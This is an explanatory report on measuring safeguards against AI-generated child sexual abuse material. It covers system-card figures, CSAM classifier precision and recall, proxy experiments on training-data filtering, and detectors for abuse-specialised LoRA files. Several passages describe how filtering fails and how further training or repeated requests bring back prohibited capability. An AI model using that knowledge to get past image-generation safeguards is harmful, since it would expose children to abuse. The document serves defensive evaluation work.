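The Tech Coalition warns against judging a company by its number of failures. Five hundred harmful outputs are half of 1,000 attempts but only 0.005% of 10 million, and the number may rise simply because the testers have improved. The warning is right, and if the public punished every reported failure, companies would have a reason to test less. But the Tech Coalition represents the industry, and a company could use the same argument to excuse almost any bad result. The best way to check whether a new test is harder is to rerun the old model on it, as OpenAI did with Images 2.0 and 2.5. If the old model fails more often than it used to, the test is probably harder.

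### Outside checks

The outside red teamers in these cards are only partly independent of OpenAI, which selects them, sets the topics and decides which results to publish. They can find problems that OpenAI's staff missed, but they don't certify the final figures. The cards for Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't name any outside body that checked the results. Google's "trust assurance" evaluators are independent of the development team, but not necessarily of Google.

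Readers can at least check a company's arithmetic when it publishes its counts. OpenAI's first Sora card gives the age classifier's accuracy as 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones, but the counts beside these figures show that they are swapped. The mistake is harmless, though readers could not have found it from percentages alone, which are all that the Sora 2 and Images 2.5 cards provide.

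The campaign group Ekō tested the finished product and reported in *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that teenagers' accounts could generate videos of school shootings, self-harm and drug abuse. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had reported 99.7% recall for self-harm in its system card. These results can both be true, because Ekō was looking for failures and OpenAI was measuring a rate on its own prompts. But a parent who read only the system card might have expected such videos to be much harder to generate.

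Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable" after the nonprofit tested Grok's app, website and X account. Outside reviewers can show that a safeguard has failed without the company's cooperation. But they can't reproduce a recall figure, because they see only what the service delivers and not the violating images its safeguards caught.

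## How well classifiers detect abuse images

A company can test a CSAM detector without creating any CSAM, because hotlines already hold images from past cases and the detector only has to tell them apart from harmless ones. OpenAI's system cards for Sora 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 give no separate results for sexual content involving minors, but in November 2026 the company published detailed results for a classifier for abuse images.

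### Known images and new ones

Hash matching, which recognises known abuse images by their digital fingerprints, requires matching software and a list of fingerprints. OpenAI recommends that its business customers use software from Microsoft, Meta and others, along with lists from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline. Because experts have confirmed the listed images, a match is strong evidence of abuse.

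NCMEC also offers a list for AI-generated CSAM, so hash matching can stop people from recirculating a generated image once someone has reported it. Hash matching can't recognise a newly generated image, so checks on finished images depend on classifiers and similar models.

A classifier scores each picture, and the service treats any picture that scores above a threshold it has chosen as suspect. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

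François and colleagues count fewer than five commercially available classifiers for new CSAM. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API are the vast majority of the outside classifiers that platforms have disclosed using. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the makers of the other classifiers don't publish model cards, partly because candid figures could attract criticism or even liability. Platforms have therefore had to choose a classifier without comparing error rates.

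### OpenAI's classifier card

The model card that OpenAI (2026) published on 16 November is the first for any CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST isn't a neutral source, because it makes free safety software and connected the classifier to its review tool at launch. OpenAI gives approved organisations free access to the classifier if they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

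A partnership with NCMEC gave OpenAI lawful, controlled access to real abuse material from past cases for training and evaluating the classifier. US law permits such access for building detectors but not for testing generators.

The card defines the classifier's categories. Recall depends on which images the developer counts as abuse, and countries disagree about some images, particularly drawings. The card also covers deduplication, the removal of repeated images. Abuse images often circulate in many slightly different copies, and if one copy is in the training data and another is in the test, a classifier can score well by recognising an image it has effectively seen before.

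A test that draws its images from past cases, even if carefully deduplicated, includes only images that somebody found. It probably underrepresents abuse that existing tools and human moderators tend to miss, so recall on that material could be lower than the test suggests.

OpenAI reports results for both photographs and AI-generated images, and a separate signal indicates whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. Police could use this signal to help identify cases where a child may be in immediate danger. It is less useful for checking a generator's own output, since the company already knows that its generator made the image.

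According to ROOST, the card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children. Age estimators, by contrast, have the most trouble with people close to 18. Very young children can't report their own abuse, so they depend more on other people or software to notice it.

### Half as many flags

OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would find about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags overall, according to Newsroom America. The existing tool may have been Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was using on uploads in 2025.

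Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 of them were abusive, a precision of 30%. The new classifier would flag 520 images, including the same 300 abusive ones, so its precision would be about 58%. Precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9, whatever the initial number of abusive images. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

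The number of harmless images flagged falls by more than 48%. In the example, it falls by 69%, from 700 to 220. Reviewers would spend much less time on them, and fewer users would have a stranger look at their family photographs.

The comparison doesn't show either tool's precision, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 96%. But if both tools found the same number of abuse images, that number was at most 520, the total the new classifier flagged. In that case, at least 480 of the old tool's 1,000 flags (48%) were wrong.

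The comparison is even less informative about recall, because two tools that find the same number of abusive images could both be missing half of those present.

### Why rare abuse produces false alarms

When abusive images are rare, most of the images a classifier flags can be harmless, even if its error rate is low. In a hypothetical example, a service checks 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier has 95% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images. It flags 95 abusive images and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 95 ÷ 1,095, or about 9%.

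The same classifier would have very different precision on other collections of a million images:

| Share of images that are abusive | Abusive images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 90.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A test set usually contains a far higher share of abuse images than ordinary traffic does, because a developer needs enough of them to measure recall. ROOST reports that, according to OpenAI's card, precision on such a set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. A service that relied on the test figure could hire far too few reviewers.

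In the invented example, a 48% reduction would cut the service's flags from 1,095 to about 570 and raise precision to about 17%. Five in six flags would still be mistakes, which is a good reason to have a person review a case before the company reports someone for a serious crime.

A classifier's mistake does less harm if it only blocks a finished picture than if it leads to someone being accused, so a generator could reasonably use a low threshold for blocking and a higher one for sending cases to reviewers. But OpenAI's users create more than 3 billion images a week, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would block about 3 million harmless ones each week.

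Abusive images are so rare that recall is also hard to measure on real traffic. The classifier in the example misses five abusive images among the almost 999,000 images it doesn't flag. Reviewers checking unflagged images at random would have to look at about 200,000 to find one it missed. Developers therefore have good reason to measure recall on a labelled collection, where they know how many images are abusive, and precision on real traffic, where reviewers only have to check the flagged images.

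### What the early partners found

Newsroom America also reports results from three companies that tried the classifier before its release. The companies measured different things, so their figures can't be averaged or ranked.

At fal, which hosts image and video models for other developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This precision is much higher than the 9% in the invented example. If abuse were as rare at fal as in that example and recall were also 95%, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.004% to give 72% precision. If the false alarm rate were 0.1% instead, about one image in 370 would have to be abusive.

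Either explanation is possible. Counting only high-confidence flags should reduce false alarms, and a company that hosts generators may attract more abuse than an ordinary photo service. But the 72% doesn't measure recall, because counting only these flags leaves out any abusive images with lower scores.

invideo AI, which makes video-generation software, reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This isn't a measure of precision, because a company may decide against a ban even when an image breaks its rules, or ban someone because of other evidence. It does suggest that reviewers took no such action in most cases, and a company that banned every flagged user automatically would have banned four times as many people.

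SafetyKit, which sells content moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This recall figure is useful because many policies and some laws are unclear about drawings. But a classifier can reach 90% recall by flagging many innocent cartoons, so the figure should be reported with a false alarm rate.

### Unequal detection

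The most worrying result in the card is the racial gap in recall. The classifier's main signal missed 38.7% of abuse images tagged as Black, about two and a half to four times the rate for the other racial groups (9.7 to 15.5%).

Lowering the threshold for everyone would probably catch more of these images, but reviewers would have to look at more harmless pictures. Using a lower threshold only for Black children would require software to guess each child's race, and its errors would affect which children the classifier protected. Better training data seems more promising if a shortage of suitable examples caused the gap, but nobody has established that it did.

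The racial tags are also crude. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical characteristics. Two children with the same tag can have very different skin tones, and a classifier's output depends on what is visible in the picture. Results by skin tone, lighting and image quality might explain more than results by race alone.

If the gap also exists for generated images, a service that uses this classifier to check its output would let through a larger share of abuse images showing Black children. A single overall recall figure would hide this difference, especially if the test set contained few such images.

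### What Rodriguez and colleagues still want

Rodriguez and colleagues welcome the card, especially its detail on the trade-off between precision and recall. They argue that OpenAI deserves credit for revealing the racial gap and should now investigate its causes and demonstrate an improvement. They note that greater transparency has led to less racial bias in other kinds of image recognition.

Their endorsement isn't entirely independent. François, one of the five authors, works for ROOST, and she, Mitchell and Matias had campaigned for model cards earlier in the year. They had good reasons to encourage the first company that published one, but they still drew attention to its worst result.

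They still find several things missing from the field:

- **Cards for other classifiers.** Without them, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's racial gap is unusually large. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, probably perform differently.
- **Common measures.** The field has no agreed standards, so even two honest developers could publish results that nobody can compare.
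- **Better demographic categories**, along with better performance across age groups.

OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarking in its card. ROOST has begun research on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. Rebecca Portnoff, who co-wrote Thorn's report on the Safety by Design commitments, leads that research. A fair benchmark would run every classifier on the same images and compare recall at the same false alarm rate. The organisation running it would not need to generate new abuse images, but it would need legal permission to hold existing ones and would have to keep them out of the developers' training data.

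### From a detector to a generator

Even a high score on a classifier benchmark doesn't show how often a generator refuses prohibited requests. Suppose two services each receive 1,000 such requests, and every request that isn't refused produces an abuse image. The first service refuses 990 requests and has a classifier with 80% recall, so it makes ten abuse images and delivers two. The second refuses none and has a classifier with 95% recall, so it makes 1,000 abuse images and delivers 50. The second service has the better classifier, but it makes 100 times as many abuse images and delivers 25 times as many.

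A published score also may not describe a particular generator's check. OpenAI's comparison with its older tool covered images that users uploaded, not ones that its generators made. Its September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a different kind of monitor for finished pictures, a safety reasoning model that applies the company's content policies. The classifier's recall doesn't measure that monitor's recall or the combined score of the whole safety stack.

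ROOST notes that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. A service could run an image classifier on individual frames, as the first Sora did with up to forty frames per clip. If each harmless frame had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 4% of harmless forty-frame clips would trigger at least one. The real figure would probably be lower because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same mistakes. But for the same reason, checking forty frames of an abusive clip gives the classifier far fewer than forty independent chances to catch it.

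A classifier's recall may be higher on images from past cases than against a persistent offender, because the past images didn't have to get past that classifier. A user whose picture is blocked can change the request and try again until the service bans them, and any abusive picture they eventually receive is one the classifier missed.

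## Experiments with lawful stand-ins

Researchers can test a CSAM detector on images from past cases, but much of the research on generators has to use lawful stand-ins. Two recent experiments use stand-ins to study concept fusion, in which a model combines concepts it learned from separate images.

A proxy experiment replaces one or both halves of the forbidden combination with something harmless. Suppose the pair is blonde hair and glasses. Researchers train a model on pictures of blonde people without glasses and other people with glasses, then check whether it can draw a blonde person wearing glasses. To test a safeguard, they train a second model in the same way but with the safeguard in place, and compare how often the two models produce the combination. If the model without the safeguard can't produce it, the other model's failure to do so isn't evidence that the safeguard works.

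To draw conclusions about CSAM, researchers must also assume that the harmless pair of concepts resembles the forbidden pair in whatever affects how easily a model combines them. Neither experiment could test that assumption.

### Hair colour and glasses

Kale and colleagues used almost exactly this design. They trained small image models on a public collection of celebrity faces. Each model's training set had 4,000 pictures of people with one hair colour and no glasses, and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with glasses and a different hair colour. No training picture combined the first hair colour with glasses, but the models could still generate blonde people wearing glasses.

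Increasing the number of examples with glasses from 750 to 1,000 raised the share of generated pictures showing the combination from about 0.1% to about 1.5%. Kale and colleagues note that earlier research on a simpler, synthetic task also found a sharp threshold.

A threshold would help developers, who can't expect to find every picture they want to remove. A modest improvement in a filter could then make a large difference, even if the filter still missed many pictures. For example, starting from 4,000 pictures with glasses, a filter that removed 75% would leave 1,000, and one that removed 81% would leave about 750.

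Even at a rate of 0.1%, someone who made 3,000 requests would have about a 95% chance of getting the combination at least once. At 1.5%, they would need about 200 requests for the same chance.

These percentages also measure propensity, or how often a model combines the two concepts without being steered towards it. Capability, or what a determined person can get the model to do, matters more for abuse. Kale and colleagues measured capability in a second test, using black hair instead of blonde. The combination appeared in about 27% of pictures when the training data included 250 examples of glasses, and in about 9% when it included only 64. A filter would have to remove more than 98% of 4,000 pictures to leave only 64. The change of hair colour makes the two tests hard to compare exactly, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

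### Removing children from the training data

Stability AI promises in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, its version of the Safety by Design commitments, to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in datasets for video, image and audio models. A developer that keeps the adult content therefore has to remove the depictions of children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found no earlier assessment of whether this filtering works, so they carried one out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They chose to filter out children partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

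The filter first has to find the children. Creţu and colleagues counted anyone under 18 as a child, in photographs or drawings, even if only part of the body was visible. They compared more than 20 automated methods, which examined the picture, its caption or both. The best method found 93.9% of the children in a sample of about 10,000 pictures of people, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. The best method that used the picture alone found 87.9% of the children but wrongly flagged only 10.9% of the adult-only pictures.

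If 7% of the pictures in a dataset of two billion showed children, a filter that caught 93.9% of them would still miss about 8.5 million. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that image models begin to imitate a particular face or artistic style after 200 to 600 training pictures. Children are a much broader category than one face, but 8.5 million is far above that range.

A filter that misses only a small share of pictures may still leave enough for a model to produce the combination. If it misses 6% of 4,000 pictures, about 240 remain, close to the 250 at which Kale and colleagues' model produced the combination 27% of the time.

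Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch on two public datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face, with and without the filter, keeping everything else as similar as they could. Their proxy for CSAM was a child wearing glasses, because glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see them as a child. Human raters judged whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

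Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty as the number of requests someone would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each request succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent requests is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the dataset | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of children the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
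| Share of all pictures the filter removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Pictures of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Requests needed after filtering, at most | 12 | 9 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |

Filtering made the combination harder to get. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from Creţu's research centre, CISPA, puts the increase at up to ten extra requests, which implies that the unfiltered CC3M model needed about two. By the formula above, each request succeeded at least 78% of the time before filtering and about 23% afterwards, so removing 94% of the children from the training data reduced the success rate by only about three-quarters.

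Creţu and colleagues take the lower number of requests for LAION-Face as a sign that filtering will do even less for commercial models, which train on billions of pictures. They may well be right, but this comparison is weak evidence. The filter also found a smaller share of the children in LAION-Face, so dataset size may not be the only reason for the difference. A better method was available, but using it to check the pictures in LAION-Face one at a time would have taken almost 33 years.

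The filtered models lost most of their remaining protection when Creţu and colleagues trained them further, and then needed at most one more request than the unfiltered models.

The researchers also tested what a perfect filter would achieve. Since nobody can build one, they used an existing image model and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data could not have included pictures of the character. They could not get the model to draw the character. After further training it could, and 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses as requested.

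They conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to open-weight models. The second conclusion seems more secure because it depends less on whether glasses are a good substitute for sexual content. It depends mainly on whether further training can restore what a filter removed, and offenders already adapt open-weight models by training them on CSAM.

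Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, but a hosted model would combine it with other safeguards, and a filter that looks weak alone could still add substantial protection. Suppose a service's other safeguards let through 4% of violating pictures, whether or not the training data was filtered. With the success rates for CC3M, a persistent user would need about 95 requests for a 95% chance of receiving a violating picture from the unfiltered model, and about 325 from the filtered one. The service would have about 230 more opportunities to notice the user and close the account.

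### The cost to ordinary pictures

A developer that removed every child from its training data would have a model that couldn't draw children's birthday parties, family portraits or most picture books. According to Creţu and colleagues, an earlier model trained without pictures of people could not draw anyone at all. Removing all people would prevent CSAM, but few customers would want the resulting model.

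Imperfect filtering also made the children in the models' pictures look older, by seven or eight years on average, as the table shows. A parent who wanted an illustration of a seven-year-old might get a teenager. One likely reason is that the filter missed more teenagers than young children, so the children left in the training data were older.

The age shift also makes the main result harder to interpret, because raters can't reliably tell a 15-year-old from an 18-year-old. Some pictures that counted as successes for the filtered models may have shown people other raters would have called adults.

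The filter removed 27% of CC3M, but only about 7% of the dataset's pictures showed a child, so roughly three in four of the discarded pictures had no child in them.

Related concepts changed too:

- **Mothers** looked older in pictures from both filtered models. Unfiltered models had often drawn them with babies, according to Koltermann, and the babies disappeared.
- **Women and mothers** looked more like paintings than photographs when the model had trained on the filtered LAION-Face data.
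- **Playgrounds** became harder to generate with LAION-Face. That dataset contains only pictures with faces, and Creţu and colleagues suspect that most of its playground pictures included children.

A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems, but with CC3M it created new ones, making playgrounds harder to generate and images of mothers more stylised. A standard measure of overall picture quality did not change significantly in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on it could easily have missed these effects.

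### From glasses to the real case

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their proxy, images of children wearing glasses. The proxy covers only pictures with visible faces, whereas abuse images may not show a face. Glasses also change only a small part of a picture, and models may be less able to combine a larger change with what they have learned about children.

Their experiment probably also made fusion look easier than it is. They filtered children out of the training data but not glasses, and the filter presumably missed a few children wearing glasses, so the models may have learned the combination partly from examples. A model trained on a real dataset that contained no CSAM would have to rely on fusion alone. Kale and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding every picture with both features, but they tested only small pictures of celebrities' faces.

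Model size probably makes the real problem worse than these experiments suggest. Kale and colleagues' models had 295 million parameters, while the largest image model examined in *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) has 12 billion. Larger models trained on more data generally combine concepts better. Kale and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how the threshold changes with model size. A developer can't infer from a threshold of 1,000 pictures in a small model how many pictures of children are safe to leave in a dataset of billions.

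A model may also represent the forbidden material differently from the proxy. Mai and colleagues warn that this could lead researchers to overstate their results or miss important failures. Choosing a proxy that seems closer to the subject may not solve the problem. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), which describes work towards a CSAM detector, notes that only some of what a model learns from adult pornography carries over to that task.

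A little evidence that models combine sexual content with depictions of minors comes from research that did not use stand-ins. ATHENE (2026), a German cybersecurity research centre, reports that when six generators were asked for erotic pictures of adults, all six produced some people classified as minors, in up to 36% of cases.

Offenders may also adapt models in ways that the researchers imitating them did not try, and they may be much more patient than an ordinary user. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could set a minimum time that misuse should take, such as 20 years. If making and checking each picture took ten seconds, someone could make about 63 million requests in that time. To keep the chance of even one success below 95%, the success rate would have to be less than about one in 21 million, whereas the filtered models' rate was closer to one in four.

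No practical study with human raters could demonstrate a rate of one in 21 million. Creţu and colleagues therefore think counting requests can show that a defence is too weak, but may not be able to show that it is strong enough. The same is broadly true of proxies, except that a safeguard could fail the proxy test and still work reasonably well against CSAM if glasses are much easier to combine with children than sexual content is. Developers should take such a failure seriously, but they can't use the proxy's failure rate as an estimate of the rate for CSAM.

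### How an authorised body could check a proxy

Mai and colleagues' proposal that authorised organisations repeat proxy experiments on real material doesn't include a procedure, but a sensible one might have four steps:

1. Researchers test several proxies on a group of models with safeguards of different strengths.
2. They record in advance what each proxy predicts about the real material, including which models should fail most often.
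3. The authorised body repeats the test on the same models with as few requests as possible, and uses software to score the results.
4. It publishes the totals and says which predictions were right, without releasing any images or prompts.

A proxy could help developers choose between safeguards even if its failure rates were wrong, as long as it ranked the models in the same order as the real test. A regulator could use it to set a maximum failure rate only if the proxy's rates matched the real ones or differed from them in a predictable way.

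The body might not need to generate many images. If the real success rates were similar to those for glasses on CC3M, 20 requests to each model would produce about 16 illegal images without the filter and about five with it, which would be enough to show that the filter helped. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.1% from one of 1.5% would take roughly 600 requests to each model, but these would produce only about ten illegal images in total.

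Some checks require no new images. Creţu and colleagues tested their child detectors on everyday pictures from the web. To find out whether the detectors also recognise children in abuse images, where detection matters most, a hotline could run them on images it already holds and report how many they miss.

Researchers can also do part of the work without authorisation by testing whether a result changes steadily as a proxy gets closer to the real subject. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) did this with apparent age in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, but they warn that success on harmless material does not guarantee success on CSAM.

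A study by Suriyakumar and colleagues is a partial precedent for the authorised step. They used lawful content to develop a way of examining LoRAs, then applied it to 126 CSAM-specialised files that they accessed through authorised organisations. But they trained their classifier on some of those files, so they did not test whether a method developed only on proxies would work on real material.

Even a successful check would apply only to the kinds of model and safeguard the body had tested. A new model might represent children or sexual content differently, so the body would have to repeat the check periodically. It should also publish the cases where a proxy predicted wrongly, because other developers may rely on the same proxy to decide whether their models are safe to release.

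## Inspecting a model without generating images

Anyone who has a LoRA file can examine it without generating images. This matters most to websites that host models for download. Their users publish thousands of new variants every month, according to *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an MIT News article by Zewe. To test each variant by prompting it, a host would have to guess which words bring out what the creator trained it to draw, generate many images and have someone look at them. If the variant had been trained to produce CSAM, the host would also be producing CSAM by testing it.

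Hosts therefore rely heavily on what uploaders tell them. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* that descriptions, tags and sample pictures are unreliable when an uploader lies or leaves something out. Even an honest uploader may reveal little. Africa and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs on one large platform and found that the information in a file depended largely on the software used to train it. About 21% of the files had a detailed training record. Another 45%, made with a different program, recorded only the base model, the number of training steps and one trigger word.

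Some existing methods examine a model's internals but don't suit CSAM. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares how a customised model and its base model process example pictures of a particular subject. The method was over 90% accurate on 690 models shared by the public, covering celebrities, cartoon characters and similar subjects. But the auditor needs example pictures, and using CSAM as examples would be illegal. Qiu and colleagues' own method doesn't need examples, because it searches for the description that best fits what a LoRA has learned. But its last step generates pictures to confirm the answer, so it has the same legal problem as prompting.

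### Gaussian probing, step by step

The usual kind of image generator starts with random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. At every step, its internal layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, and attaching a LoRA changes them. Gaussian probing, which Suriyakumar and colleagues introduced in April 2026, uses these changes to infer what kind of pictures someone trained the LoRA on:

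1. Attach the LoRA to its base model.
2. Feed in random noise, without a prompt.
3. Record the activations in a chosen layer at each of 30 steps.
4. Repeat this with more samples of noise and average all the recordings into one list of numbers.
5. Give that list to a classifier trained on LoRAs whose type is already known.

If *H*ₜ(*n*) is the list of activations at step *t* for noise sample *n*, the summary *S* for *m* samples and *T* steps is:

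*S* = (1 / *mT*) × the sum of *H*ₜ(*n*) over all samples and steps

With 512 samples and 30 steps, *S* is the average of 15,360 lists. Averaging cancels out the peculiarities of each noise sample and leaves whatever the LoRA does consistently. For each type of LoRA (harmless, adult sexual or CSAM), the classifier multiplies every number in *S* by a learned weight and adds up the products, then chooses the type with the highest total. In the CSAM test, the researchers did this for several layers and combined the outputs.

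The inspection never produces an image. Suriyakumar explains in Zewe's article that the team does not run the model "all the way to the end". A cautious lawyer might still ask whether the partly denoised data in the model's memory counts as data that can be converted into an image.

Gaussian probing runs 512 samples through 30 steps, which takes roughly as much computation as generating 512 ordinary images. It does save human effort, because nobody has to write prompts or look at the results.

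### The test on 126 files

Suriyakumar and colleagues started with lawful material, training 1,000 LoRAs on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, with randomly varied settings. They then compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that used a compressed version of each LoRA's raw weights. Both methods separated the two groups almost perfectly. When the researchers held back whole datasets for the test, the raw-weight classifier outperformed Gaussian probing on two of the three base models.

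They attribute this to a signal other than sexual content. On those two base models, a classifier using raw weights could also distinguish LoRAs trained on two different collections of harmless pictures, while one using Gaussian probing mostly could not. The raw-wethe classifier might therefore learn to recognise particular collections instead of sexual content. This is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because recognising familiar collections shouldn't help with unfamiliar ones.

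The main test used third-party LoRAs for three open-weight base models with 860 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers downloaded around 1,000 harmless and adult LoRAs from Civitai, a model-hosting platform. The 126 CSAM-specialised LoRAs stayed with authorised organisations, and the researchers never possessed them or any abuse images. They also withheld how these files were found and verified, to avoid helping people locate them.

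Gaussian probing identified all 126 files. The last column below gives the lowest true recall that would still allow a 5% chance of a perfect score. For *n* files, this is the *n*th root of 0.05.

| Base model | CSAM-specialised LoRAs | Noise samples per LoRA | Recall in the test | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 | 512 | 100% | 85% |
| Middle | 34 | 512 | 100% | 92% |
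| Largest | 74 | 4 | 100% | 96% |

Even these limits are optimistic, because they treat the files as independent and typical of what a host would receive. The researchers split the files into training and test groups five times. With 18 files, the classifier would have trained on about a dozen and been tested on about four each time. If one person had made several of the files, or trained them on the same pictures, the classifier could have been tested on near-copies of its training examples. Readers can't check this without knowing where the files came from. The files may also differ from what a host would receive because somebody had already found them, as with abuse images from past cases.

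Zewe's article describes the method as "100 percent accurate" at identifying these LoRAs, but that figure is recall. The method also wrongly classified some harmless LoRAs as CSAM-specialised: fewer than 1% for the two smaller base models and 4.2% for the largest. The higher rate may be partly because security and computing limits restricted the researchers to four noise samples. The method also flagged roughly 2 to 4% of the adult LoRAs.

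Some of those adult LoRAs may have been flagged correctly. The researchers had sorted the Civitai files using keywords in names and descriptions and a classifier that checked the sample pictures. Hosts already use much the same clues, which could easily miss a LoRA whose creator had included abuse images in its training data. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend inspecting the flagged adult files to find out.

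The raw-weight classifier did much worse on CSAM. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen CSAM-specialised LoRA above a randomly chosen LoRA of another type, was between 0.68 and 0.87. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A few dozen examples are probably too few to show which of the many raw weights matter.

Suriyakumar and colleagues present their headline figure as evidence that the classes are separable in their data, and do not claim near-perfect detection on a working platform. Three of the eight authors work for Thorn, which may help organisations deploy the method, so an independent test on new files would be especially useful.

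### Reading the weights alone

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues published a method that doesn't run the model at all. A LoRA changes many of the base model's layers by adding a grid of numbers, Δ*W*, to each layer's weights. In the simplest case, the grid has this form:

Δ*W* = *γwa*ᵀ

Here *a* represents the input that triggers the change, *w* is what the LoRA adds to the layer's output, and *γ* is the strength. For an input *x*, the output changes by *γ*(*a*ᵀ*x*)*w*. The input affects only how much of *w* the layer adds. If someone trained the LoRA to draw woodpeckers, *w* should relate to woodpeckers.

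The change in a real LoRA is a sum of several such terms. Africa and colleagues rank the terms by strength with singular value decomposition, a standard technique, and keep only the direction of *w* from the strongest one in each layer. For the smallest base model, this gives 12,480 numbers from 16 layers. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to predict the subject of the training pictures. An ordinary processor can do all of this, and because the model never runs, it doesn't produce even a partial image.

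The researchers trained and tested the classifier only on lawful stand-ins. The main test used 957 LoRAs they had made themselves, covering seven kinds of subject, such as birds, landscapes and faces. They also ran Gaussian probing on the same files, so the two methods can be compared directly.

| | Gaussian probing | Weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | Yes | No |
| CSAM-specialised LoRAs tested | 126 | None |
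| AUROC, seven kinds of subject | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| AUROC, faces of children, youths and adults | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| AUROC, groups of related species | 0.860 | 0.987 |

Neither method is clearly better. Combining them raised the AUROC for the seven subjects to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each detects something the other misses. These scores can make the methods seem more accurate than they are. The weights-only classifier's first guess was right only about 76% of the time, averaged across the seven subjects, because it often confused birds with scenes or textures.

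The results on faces matter most for child safety. Africa and colleagues trained 300 LoRAs on computer-generated faces, each on a single age group, and the classifier could tell the groups apart almost perfectly. They then applied it to 627 LoRAs that had nothing to do with age. It was never more than 70% confident that one of these belonged to a particular age group, so a host using it wouldn't get many confident false alarms about unrelated models. On another 270 LoRAs, trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, its "child" score closely tracked the share of children (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect).

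However, a LoRA trained on pictures of children is usually innocent. An illustrator might make one to keep a six-year-old heroine looking the same throughout a picture book, and this classifier would presumably flag it with high confidence. A host would also need to detect sexual content and combine the two results, much as some image filters combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. Africa and colleagues haven't tested that combination.

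The obvious next experiment is to run the weights-only method on the 126 files that Suriyakumar and colleagues used. The authorised organisations already hold the files, and nobody would have to generate any images.

### What a host could do with a flag

False alarms are a bigger problem on a real platform than in these tests. Suppose users upload 10,000 LoRAs in a month and ten specialise in CSAM. A detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce about 210 flags, of which 200 would be mistakes.

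A trained reviewer can look at a picture flagged by an image classifier, but can't lawfully generate pictures from a flagged LoRA to check whether the detector was right. The host can withhold the file, examine its description and sample pictures, and check what else the uploader has published. If that doesn't settle the question, the host has to decide using the detector's score. A score alone would be a poor reason to report the uploader to the police, so a sensible host would use it to decide which files to examine first.

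Hosts are under growing pressure to act. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI Forensics, a European watchdog, found that only 3% of image tools on the hosting platform Hugging Face had any moderation. The next day, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the European Commission was examining the findings.

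In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were using models from the site to create child sexual exploitation material. Everyone who uploads a model must now take steps to minimise the risk of this misuse. Hugging Face must enforce the rule when it learns of a breach, and could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it fails to meet its legal duties.

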